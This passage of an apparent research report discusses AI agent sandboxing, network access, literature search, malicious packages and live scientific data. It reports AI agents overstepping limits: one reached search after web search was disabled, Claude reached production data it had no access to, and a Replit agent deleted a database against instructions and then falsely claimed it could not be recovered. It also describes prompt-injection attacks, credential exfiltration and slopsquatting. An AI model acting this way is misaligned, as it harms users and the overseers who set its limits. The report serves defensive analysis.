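UK AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations and is now adding such controls to the simulated networks it uses for cybersecurity tests. Staff must justify internet access each time, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It hopes to keep the tests realistic, which is why it had allowed open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer the institute's standard.

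| Organisation | Work stopped or restricted | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, other work needed upgrades first, and the largest planned training run was on hold |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | By 31 August, tests and most training had resumed, while some environments awaited manual review or a better monitor |
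| Anthropic, October | Internet access in all evaluations | Off until the company can guarantee control |
| AISI | All related evaluations, and internal access to the most capable models | Internet access needs a justification |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause covered some aspects of training. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also restricted tests of frontier models that could run code or reach outside tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI describes significant costs and delays to its research but gives no figures.

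These pauses show that both companies were willing to accept some delay to fix their sandboxes and monitoring. But the pauses were short, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that neither company is stopping. Each company also changed several things at once, so even a year without incidents would not show how much the network restrictions had contributed.

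### Settings that leave a route open

An operator can turn web access off and still leave the agent a way to search. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents built on Codex in visual games, mazes and command-line tasks between 21 September and 10 October. The agents were not supposed to look anything up, so Rodionov set Codex's web search to "disabled" and put each agent in a container whose proxy allowed connections only to the domains the model service needed.

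Search was still available through a second tool, part of a separate feature called Codex Apps, because the setting had turned off only the built-in search. The proxy did not block the second tool either, presumably because the tool sent its requests through the model service, which the proxy had to allow.

Rodionov found the problem by auditing the logs. Agents had tried to use the second tool in 15 of 8,424 runs (0.18%). The rate may be low partly because a search offers little help in an unfamiliar maze. The 15 attempts were spread over five blocks, each a complete set of tasks for one version of the agent. Rodionov excluded all five blocks, whether or not the searches had worked, and lacked the resources to repeat them. Judging by the block sizes, this removed 415 runs, about 5% of the total. Turning off the whole Apps feature blocked access to the tool.

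Anthropic's own products have had similar gaps. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's servers, because the agent cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this leak by having the proxy reject any key other than the session's own. It now describes allowlisting a site as granting access to every function the site offers.

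Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the folder's settings first. A developer who downloaded someone else's project could therefore run an attacker's commands before answering the question.

After the July incidents, Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had made use of various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox.

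Anthropic requires testers to check the configuration before each evaluation, which should catch some of these gaps, depending on how they check. A tester who tried to open a web page from the command line in Rodionov's containers would have found the network closed. To find the open route, the tester would have had to try every tool the agent could call.

### The debate over whether sandboxes are enough

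AI developers and security companies often argue that a sandbox should not be an agent's only protection. Many agents need some outside connection to do their work, and as the Cowork leak showed, an attacker may be able to misuse a connection that the operator has deliberately allowed. The chance of damage from a particular action is

P(damage) = P(attempt) · P(success | attempt)

where the first factor is the chance that the agent attempts the action, and the second is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Training, instructions and filters on the model mostly lower the first factor, and a sandbox lowers the second. In UK AISI's July tests the internet was open, so the sandbox did little to lower the second factor for actions on public websites. The institute writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

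A malicious prompt can succeed almost every time. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not have detected the attack, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

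Protections in the model are also weaker against persistent attackers. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and adapted to its responses. UK AISI advises that good containment should not depend on a model not testing its boundaries.

A sandbox still depends on the model's behaviour, though less than the other protections do. The chance that the sandbox fails can rise as models get better at finding flaws in software, and it also depends on the people who build the sandbox. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software has been dependable in its products, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed.

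Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recommends fixed technical controls wherever possible, with instructions and safeguards in the model as additional defences. Sophos was encouraged that more advanced models had behaved better in Anthropic's July incidents, though Anthropic's later resampling weakened that evidence.

Companies on both sides of this argument have something to sell. Sophos is a security vendor. Logan Kelly, writing on the website of the software company Waxell, argues that operators need a written record of what an agent may do and a check of its actions against that record, then presents a Waxell product that provides this. Anthropic and OpenAI can more easily sell agents with more access if customers believe that a sandbox can limit the damage an agent does. If customers believe that sandboxes are not enough, the safeguards in the two companies' own models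 become a selling point. Findings that count against a vendor's own product, such as the 24 successful thefts in 25 attempts, deserve more weight than its general advice, though a company chooses which of its failures to publish.

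## Papers and code repositories in scientific work by AI

An agent doing research needs papers, but some publishers charge for access or block automated visitors. It also needs software that strangers have posted in public repositories. Without these sources, the agent may miss much of the relevant research or repeat published work, but access to them can expose it to false findings and malicious code.

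### A search for 102 known articles

Counting the articles a literature search missed requires a complete list of those it should have found. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had such a list for the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review led by Schultz had systematically searched for articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102. In July and August 2026, the researchers gave the same prompt to find articles with the phrase to five AI tools, none of which had access to the review. They then reran two of the tools in a browser signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

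| Tool | Found without a controlled login | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | Not tested |

Together, the five tools found 57 of the articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so its true figure may be higher. Codex and Claude Code each used the same model and prompt in both runs, and had no login in the first. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that access limited the search more than ability did. Each tool ran only once per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 79.

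Four barriers account for much of what the tools missed:

- **Subscriptions.** Most of the gain from logging in came from journals on Wiley's platform, where Codex went from 21 of 62 articles to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53. The login also got the agents past some sites that had blocked them, so the test cannot fully separate subscriptions from bot controls.
- **Bot controls.** The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year. Its website admitted Codex, which found 8 of the 11 without a login, but refused Claude Code, which found none. Google Scholar interrupted both agents with a CAPTCHA.
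- **Indexing.** Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar searches full text and returned 183.
- **Scanned pages.** Wiley supplies articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 as images, in which a text search cannot match a phrase. The five tools together found 2 of 11 such articles, compared with 7 of 11 from the same period in other journals.

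The test was unusually demanding in one respect, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the phrase "Spanish plume" only in passing. But even of the 18 that discuss it substantially, no tool found more than 12 without the controlled login. Closed access also skewed the results towards recent work. Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onward without a login, and 72% and 74% with one.

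The tools could misjudge papers even when they had access to them. In a separate test, three tools received all 102 articles as files and had no web access. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles but misclassified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Two experts rated the tools' written reviews without knowing which tool had produced each one, and gave higher marks for accuracy than for insight.

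### Research that leaves out closed papers

Many research systems have no library login. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe one that relies on open-access papers because licensed access for software costs too much. They report that about half of newly published papers are open access. The share exceeds 80% in astronomy but is below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering, although the field estimates date from 2018.

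Weidener and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Lau and Golder, in which AI tools limited to open-access papers found 39.5% of the relevant studies and traditional comprehensive searches found 94.5%. The two kinds of search differ in more than access, so paywalls may explain only part of the gap. Relying on open-access papers also biases the sample, since many of the most influential journals still rely on subscriptions.

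In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) observed how gaps in access to papers affect the choice of research problems. They told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without supplying any scientific ideas. The agents gathered a collection of papers, chose problems from it and extended its results. Papers that neither the agents nor the researchers could access contributed nothing, so open problems stated only in those papers went unsolved. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a growing share of research will not use closed papers, and that anything presented as public knowledge should be readable by both people and machines.

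The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The ideas in a paywalled paper can still reach an agent through a preprint, a later article that cites the paper, or the model's training data. Gusev and Bernal Neira did not repeat their runs with a larger collection to see what changed. Removing paywalls would not be enough if publishers' websites still blocked agents, as the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code.

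Wide access does not guarantee good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, the open web and an email account. It could submit drafts to AI reviewing services through its browser and receive the reviews by email.

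The original authors, who graded the results, were impressed by the agents' literature reviews but rejected both papers, mainly because the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents' papers cited 36 and 16 works, compared with 69 and 52 in the originals. In earlier trials without the model's reasoning mode, the agents had only skimmed the literature, so how thoroughly a model reads matters as well as whether it has access. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues ran no agent without web access, so their study cannot show how much the web contributed. Tang and Yang's comparison of idea generators gave no sign that literature search made ideas more valuable.

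### How to check that a result is new

An agent can often check a proof or calculation with the files it has, but to find out whether the result is new, it has to compare the result with published work. An offline agent may rediscover a known result because the earlier paper appeared after its knowledge cutoff or was never in its training data. It may also reproduce an argument it learned in training without knowing the source.

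Mathematicians have found several AI proofs that did not credit related work. The First Proof project tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), all three referees of one AI solution asked for revisions because it did not cite similar arguments in the literature. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes solutions from that batch that followed an earlier proof line by line, down to its notation, without naming the source. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood makes a milder complaint in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), that an AI-written paper did not properly reference closely related ideas.

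*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports figures on AI work on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which volunteers track on a public website. In one project, an AI system and then human experts went through 700 problems that the site listed as open. They classified 13 as resolved, but 8 of those already had solutions in the literature. The paper also counts AI solutions that were made with little human involvement and had no known comparable work at the time. Such work turned up later for about 30% of them. People search the literature on Erdős problems unusually thoroughly, so undetected duplicates may be more common elsewhere.

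The system of Weidener and colleagues checks the novelty of a biological hypothesis in five steps:

1. A language model splits the hypothesis into an intervention, its target, the outcome measured and the organism, and lists synonyms for each.
2. A program searches several databases with combinations of these terms, and searches a local store of papers by meaning.
3. It sorts the papers by whether the title and abstract mention the intervention, the target, both or neither.
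4. For the best matches, it looks in any stored full text for sentences that mention both.
5. The model labels the hypothesis as identical to earlier work, narrower, broader, a near miss or new.

The fourth step works only when the system has a paper's full text, so a result reported only in the body of a closed-access paper can look new. The method can also fail when two fields use different words for the same thing. For example, a laboratory paper may describe a drug's effect in biochemical terms, while a clinical trial reports only what happened to patients.

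How much an empty search proves depends on how good the search was. Let π be the chance, before searching, that somebody has already published the result, and s the chance that the search would find it in that case. If the search finds nothing,

P(new | nothing found) = (1 − π) / (1 − π·s)

Suppose the chance that a result is new, π, is 50%, which is where it stays if the agent doesn't search. If s, the chance that a search finds an existing report of the result, is the 39.5% that Lau and Golder measured for open-access tools, an empty search raises the chance that the result is new to only 62%. If s is the 94.5% they measured for comprehensive searches, an empty search raises it to 95%. These figures are stand-ins, and the true s could be higher if several papers report the same result, or lower if they use unfamiliar terms.

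Even a careful search can miss an earlier solution. After an AI system solved Erdős problem 728, a volunteer with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore describes the problem as solved with no prior solution found, and notes that one may exist. Failing to find a result in a database of formal proofs alone would be much weaker evidence that it is new. *Beyond Correctness* points out that Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, lacks many published results as well as trivial ones that nobody bothered to add.

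When an AI system searches online to check whether a research idea is new, its queries disclose the unpublished idea. Searching a local index of papers avoids this, but the index lacks the newest papers, where a competitor's result is most likely to be.

### Risks of reading the literature

Models without search sometimes invent references, and search reduces this problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found no invented references among 1,814 from one system that checks its references before finishing a paper. A real reference can still fail to support the claim. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter to a half of citations by current models with web search do not support the specific statement they accompany.

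An AI's claims about papers are easier to check when it quotes them. Lotz and Wenzel gave an agent access to PubMed and full-text articles and had it support its assessments with exact quotations. They then read every cited work and found occasional errors, including one-sided assessments and wrong author names. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a program to check quotations against the articles. All 201 from Codex and Claude Code matched word for word, as did 94 of 101 from Google's NotebookLM.

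An AI can quote an article accurately and still repeat the article's mistake. One of the AI reviews of the Spanish plume called it a warm, moist layer, as several of the 102 articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert noticed the error because the correct definition was well known. Invented data in an otherwise normal paper could be much harder to spot, since there may be nothing to compare them with.

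Live access can make an agent safer when papers are retracted. A journal normally posts a retraction notice on its website, but copies saved earlier do not change, so an agent working from a local collection may rely on a retracted paper. With access to the publisher's page or a list of retractions, it could check first.

Authors can hide text in a paper for AI readers, such as a request to describe the findings as important. This is prompt injection, but success rates measured on web pages may not apply to papers. Blocking an agent's outbound channels would not stop the hidden text from changing its review of the paper.

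Contracts and licences can limit what an agent may do with the papers and programs it can open. A library's contract may allow a person to read articles but forbid automated bulk downloads, and permission to read does not include permission to republish. Al Kalbani and colleagues released their prompts and the tools' outputs but not the publishers' files. Some software licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to release the whole program on the same terms. If an agent copies a function without its licence, the user may never learn of this obligation.

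### Code and models from public repositories

Public code saves an agent from writing everything itself. Package registries supply tested libraries, and project pages list known bugs and their fixes. Researchers often release the code behind a paper, so others can compare new methods with the original. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI review criticised one agent's paper for comparing its method with the agent's own versions of competing methods. Beating those versions is weaker evidence than beating the released code. OWE-Bench's null result does not measure these benefits, because its agents could not download code.

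Downloaded code can be malicious, and an agent can end up installing malicious code because a model invented a package name. An attacker asks models for code, notes which of the imported packages do not exist, and registers one of those names. When a model later suggests the same package to someone else, installing it runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

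Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often language models name software packages that do not exist. Five models produced 199,840 answers to programming questions in April 2026, and in November Churilov checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that did not exist when the model named it. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

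Attackers seem to have used few of these opportunities so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), at least one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and defenders sometimes register such names too. If models suggest these 25 names as often as the other invented ones, about 1 in 2,000 package mentions would lead to one of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

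Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it. A lookup would catch unregistered names, but it would not show that a registered package is safe, since neither registry reviews first uploads. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to real packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The models produced bad names in 0–10% of routine coding tasks and 40–73% of tasks designed to provoke such names.

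Attackers can also imitate a whole project. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of an OpenAI model that the security company discovered on 7 May. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run an included program. On Windows, that program downloaded software from other sites to steal saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

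The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names following two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face has removed the repository. HiddenLayer wrote its warning for human users, but an agent that picks a model by popularity and follows its setup instructions could make the same mistake. An allowlist containing Hugging Face would have allowed the download, but if the list left out the other sites, the program could not have fetched the software that did the stealing.

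### Local collections, vetted mirrors and library logins

For research, the main options between only local files and the open web are a collection of papers, a mirror with only vetted packages, and a login to the lab's library.

| Option | What the agent gains | What it may still lack | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper collection | Full text, with no outside requests | Papers that nobody included, and later retractions | Errors or hidden instructions in the stored papers |
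| Vetted package mirror | Approved libraries and versions | New or unusual packages | Malicious code that passes the check |
| Institutional login | Subscription papers in their current versions | Scanned text, and sites that refuse agents | Misuse of the account or breach of its licence |

A local collection of papers works well when the relevant papers are already known, especially if the agent also has to work on unpublished data. It works poorly for checking whether an idea is new, since the lab may not have known about the paper that matters.

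A mirror protects against invented names only if it refuses packages that nobody has approved. One that fetches any name on request would deliver the attacker's package. Operators can also delay new uploads for some days to give others time to discover malware, but this holds back security fixes too, and the delay may be too short. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical malicious program, which another account had uploaded 13 days before the company's discovery. Agents should have no way to write to the mirror, as OpenAI's incidents showed.

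The library login has the strongest measured benefit of the three, at least for finding papers, but it carries the most risk. Codex and Claude Code worked in a browser with the user's logged-in sessions, which on an ordinary computer could include email and other accounts. A separate browser profile with only the library login would limit the damage from a hostile page. Keeping the credentials outside the sandbox would help with accidents as well. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues saved an access token in its code repository with no attacker involved.

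Labs can also combine the options. A librarian or a simple download program could use the login to fetch papers, where the licence allows it, and the agent could read them offline. When the agent found a reference it needed, it would add the paper to a list for the next batch. The agent would never hold the login or browse the web, but it would have to wait for each batch. That delay matters little in a month-long review, but it would greatly slow an agent that could otherwise follow hundreds of references in an afternoon.

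## Live scientific data and restricted databases

Whether an agent needs live access to scientific data depends on how quickly the data lose value and how often the source changes. Papers are usually still useful a day later, but some data lose much of their value within a day because the event they describe has faded or moved on. The Protein Data Bank publishes new entries once a week, so a copy made just after each release stays about as current as the archive until the next one.

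### Alerts from the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs a new region of the southern sky about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts an older picture of the same region and sends an alert for each change, such as an exploding star or a moving asteroid. The observatory issued its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of 24 February 2026. It expects to eventually issue up to seven million a night, each within two minutes of the image. Its ten-year survey was officially under way by the end of June, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026).

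Seven million alerts over a ten-hour night is more than 190 a second. Astronomers therefore rely on brokers, software services that classify the alerts, compare them with other catalogues and pass on the ones a user wants. Only seven brokers receive the full stream directly because bandwidth is limited, according to a draft description of the system by Rubin Observatory (2026). The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) gives a planning figure of up to 10 million alerts a night, 10–20 times the output of current surveys such as the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) in California. It describes the combined volume and speed of the alerts as a defining bottleneck for the field.

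The actual flow of alerts varies a great deal. In a May presentation, Blum (2026) described preparations to add templates and raise the volume about tenfold. In November, a repair to the camera's cooling system kept the telescope closed for eleven nights. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports 23,301 good detections from 17 processed images that week, nearly all from the night the telescope reopened. During the closure, a copy of the alerts would have been as current as the live stream.

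### Language models that classify events and plan observations

Brokers mostly use specialised machine-learning programs, which are accurate but give a label or score without a reason. A language model can also explain its classification, which may help an astronomer decide whether to use telescope time on an object. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 1,500 real ZTF alerts, divided equally among supernovae, active galactic nuclei, variable stars, asteroids and false detections. Each model saw three small images and 19 measurements from the object's first alert.

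Claude Opus 4.7 did best, classifying 60.6% of alerts correctly, where guessing would give 20%. Human experts scored 30.7%, but the reported margin of error implies that they classified only about 75 alerts, and astronomers normally have measurements from several nights. The models also rated their own reasoning, and 11 of the 13 configurations rated it as passing on more than 90% of alerts, so these ratings would be little help in choosing which alerts a person should check. Newer models may do better, but at 190 alerts a second it makes more sense to show a language model only the alerts a broker has already selected.

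Language models can also read the circulars in which astronomers report their observations to one another. In *Toward Autonomous Radio Follow-up of Multi-messenger Transients with RADAR*, Hategan-Marandiuc, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2026) gave three models the circulars about GW170817, a collision of two neutron stars seen in 2017, and asked for every radio measurement in them. The models had no web access or other tools. GPT-5.5 did best, getting every measurement right in 79% of the circulars. Most errors were omissions, and even one omission means a person has to review the whole circular. The circulars have been public since 2017, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training.

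The same team had GPT-5.5 turn requests in ordinary language into observing schedules for the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico. Four of six schedules met all 21 of the team's criteria, and the other two did not match the requested total time. The test was small, and two of the six schedules were for targets the team had also used to develop the prompt. A person ran the model for each schedule. The observatory checks every schedule automatically and then manually before it enters the queue.

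StarWhisper, an agent described in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), likewise submits its planned observations for verification before carrying them out. *RevolIACT* (2026) proposes a network of gamma-ray telescopes that would skip this step. Its central agent would rank the alerts from brokers and assign telescopes to the most promising ones without waiting for a human decision. Speed matters because the gamma rays from an event can fade within seconds, although its radio emission may last for months or years.

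Some of the delay comes from the format of an alert, regardless of who makes the decision. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (2026) reports that machine-readable alerts greatly shorten the time it takes to redirect Rubin to an event. As of 2 July, no stream of these alerts existed for potentially hazardous asteroids.

### What a daily or weekly copy would lose

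Suppose that the value of pointing another telescope at an event halves every h days. After a delay of t days, the remaining value is

V(t) = V₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where V₀ is the value of observing at once. If an agent gets a fresh copy of the alerts every T days, an event may have happened just after the last copy or just before the new one. Averaging over all the possible delays gives

average share kept = h · (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (T · ln 2)

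For a half-life of one day and a daily copy, this is 0.5 / 0.693, or 72%. The half-lives in the table are illustrative.

| Half-life of the observation's value | Alert after two minutes | Daily copy | Weekly copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 6% | 1% |
| 1 day | almost 100% | 72% | 20% |
| 10 days | almost 100% | 97% | 79% |
| 100 days | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

A daily copy would therefore be nearly useless for a flash that fades in an hour but adequate for a slow radio source. The formula assumes that events arrive evenly around the clock, but Rubin observes only at night, so a copy made each morning would lose somewhat less than the table shows.

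Other studies do not benefit from fast access to data. An agent that counts how many stars vary over a year can use old data, and a fixed copy has the advantage of not changing during the analysis. Rubin also plans to release a fixed dataset each year.

### Hurricane forecasts

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which forecasters build from satellite, aircraft, balloon and surface observations. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state leads to the next, but their training data doesn't include the location of today's storms.

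With current observations, these models now predict storm paths very well. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the company's model can give an extra day of warning. AFP reported in November ("AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots") that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September, the model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

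DeepMind's lead has grown since the 2025 season. In its review of that season, the National Hurricane Center found that its own track forecasts generally beat most other models, with DeepMind's slightly ahead at short range. Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 shows what can be at stake, though a single storm proves little. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

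Old data lengthen a forecast. If E(L) is the average error of a forecast L days ahead, a model that starts from data d days old has an error of about

E(L + d)

Suppose the average error is 80 km at two days and 120 km at three. With day-old data, a two-day warning requires a three-day forecast, so its average error rises by half. If AFP's comparison holds, DeepMind's model with day-old data would be about as accurate as the earlier models were with current data. Week-old data might not include the storm.

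### Delivering data in one direction

Fresh data do not require an open connection. With one-way delivery, data go into the sandbox and the agent has no network route out:

1. A program outside the sandbox subscribes to the source.
2. It checks that each message has the expected format and discards any that do not.
3. It puts the message in a folder that the agent can read but not change.
4. The agent analyses the data, and a person collects the results.

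The outside program makes any requests to the source, so the agent needs no outbound channel. Rubin, for example, distributes its alerts through Kafka, a messaging system in which the recipient's software requests messages from a server. Some high-security sites enforce one-way flow with a data diode, a device that can physically carry signals in only one direction.

Rubin's alerts suit this arrangement well. Each one contains small images and the object's measurements from the previous 12 months, so that users do not have to query the observatory's databases. An agent could compare the alerts with a group's unpublished observations without being able to leak those observations over the network. Hostile text could still distort the agent's conclusions, but hidden instructions are much easier to place in a free-text circular than in an alert made of numbers and images.

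| Task | Is one-way delivery enough? |
|---|---|
| Classify tonight's alerts | Yes |
| Forecast a hurricane's path | Yes, if current observations arrive on schedule |
| Compare new protein structures with unpublished ones | Yes |
| Look up an object in a catalogue that nobody supplied | No, because the agent has to send a query |
| Steer a telescope | No, because a command has to leave |
| Order an experiment and adapt the next one to its result | No, because an order has to leave each time |

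For telescopes and experiments, an operator can let the agent send requests only through a fixed form. The agent enters, say, a target's coordinates, an instrument and a duration, and a separate program checks the entries before anything leaves. This check could easily have caught the two schedules of the wrong length. *A Multi-Level Validation and Traceability Framework for AI-Generated Telescope Scheduling Decisions* (2026) pairs the ways AI-made schedules fail with checks of this kind. A person can also approve the form if there is time, though not for a gamma-ray flash that lasts seconds. The form is still an outbound channel, as Lampson's bill was, because an agent could hide a little data in the last digits of a coordinate.

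### Reading, querying and writing

"Database access" can mean permission to read, query or write. Reading retrieves stored records as they are. Querying makes the database's server search or calculate something, and writing changes the database's contents for later users.

An agent can read from a local copy, which would have been enough for the OpenAI agents that went looking for a protein database file. The main risks are that a record is wrong or that the copy is out of date. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious case from the observatory's test phase in 2025. Engineers had added a read-only copy of a central database to reduce the load on the original. When the copy fell out of date, it blocked access until somebody reset it, and the system that produces alerts missed 22% of the science images taken from 12 July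 to the end of the test phase. The team has since added checks that detect the problem earlier.

The engineers needed the copy because the databases were getting too many queries. On two nights in early July, more than a thousand of the observatory's own programs used the databases at once, and some queries slowed down or failed, even though the system was built for heavy use. A public database with a small staff could have more trouble if a thousand agents each sent it a query every second, for a total of 3.6 million an hour. Limiting each user's queries helps, and so does downloading one copy for all the agents to share.

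Queries can also reveal private data even when the server returns only totals. Suppose a health database reports that 12 patients in a district have a certain disease, and that 11 do when people born on 3 May 1961 are excluded. If a neighbour knows that only one person in the district has that birth date, the two answers disclose that person's diagnosis. An agent that sends many harmless-looking queries could obtain such a pair by accident. Database owners can refuse to report small groups, but both totals here might be large enough to report, so some owners also add random noise or keep track of earlier queries.

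Mistakes made when writing to a database are the hardest to undo. Rubin's software matches each new detection with the objects in its database, so a false entry can change how it interprets later images. Findeisen and colleagues consider a failed job safe to repeat only if it has not updated that database, and they expect that a person will have to reconcile the records after some failures. In biology, programs often label a new protein by copying the label of a similar one, so one false entry can spread to many others. An agent's entries should therefore go to a holding area until a curator or an automatic check accepts them.

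Agents have already damaged and exposed live databases outside science. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Read-only permission would have prevented the deletion, but not the Anthropic incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a company's production data, because nobody had given that agent any access to that database.

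### Health records

Medical researchers often need patient records that the law forbids anyone to publish. A secure research environment lets approved researchers analyse such records on computers that the data holder controls. Typically they cannot download the records or reach the open internet, and staff check each table or chart before it is released. In OpenSAFELY, a stricter system for records in England, researchers write their programs using made-up records. The system runs the programs on the real records, and the researchers see only results that have passed a check.

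The same division of work would suit an agent. It could write and correct a program with full web access and only made-up records, and the environment could then run the program offline. The agent would therefore never have the private data in Willison's trifecta. However, made-up records lack many of the oddities of real ones, so the program may fail on the real data. The error message may then contain a patient's details. If the agent has to read the records directly, the model should run inside the environment, because sending a record to an AI developer's servers takes it out of the environment.

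Removing names is often not enough to protect patients' privacy. EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology, warns that combining individually low-risk records can identify people. One dataset might give a birth date and another a postcode, and an AI agent with access to both could join them in seconds. EBRC argues that managed access makes it safe to open more data, since different users can get different levels of detail.

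Another option is to leave the data where they are and send the calculation to them. Hategan-Marandiuc and colleagues do this with telescope data that belong to different groups. A central program proposes values θ for the properties of an exploded source, and each site k calculates how well they fit its own measurements. The program adds up the answers:

log L(θ) = Σ_k log L_k(θ)

Here L_k(θ) is the likelihood of site k's data if θ is correct. The raw measurements never leave their site. The first version ran about 40 times slower than an ordinary analysis on one machine, taking four hours instead of about six minutes. Handling many requests at the same time removed nearly all of that slowdown. The astronomers wanted to protect ownership of their data, but patients need stronger protection. A long series of answers can reveal a good deal about the data behind them, so a hospital would have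 to limit the number of requests or make the answers less precise.

### Tiered access to data on dangerous pathogens

Patient records are sensitive because exposing them could harm the people they describe. Some data on viruses and bacteria are sensitive because an AI model trained on them might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a related 2026 article in *Science*, calls on governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The plan would restrict about 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, in which co-author Jassi Pannu discusses it.

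*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) proposes separate controls on access to finished models. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and recommends requiring more proof of a user's identity and purpose as the risk rises. Controls on both data and models may be necessary, because anybody with the data and enough computing power can train a substitute for a model that a developer withholds.

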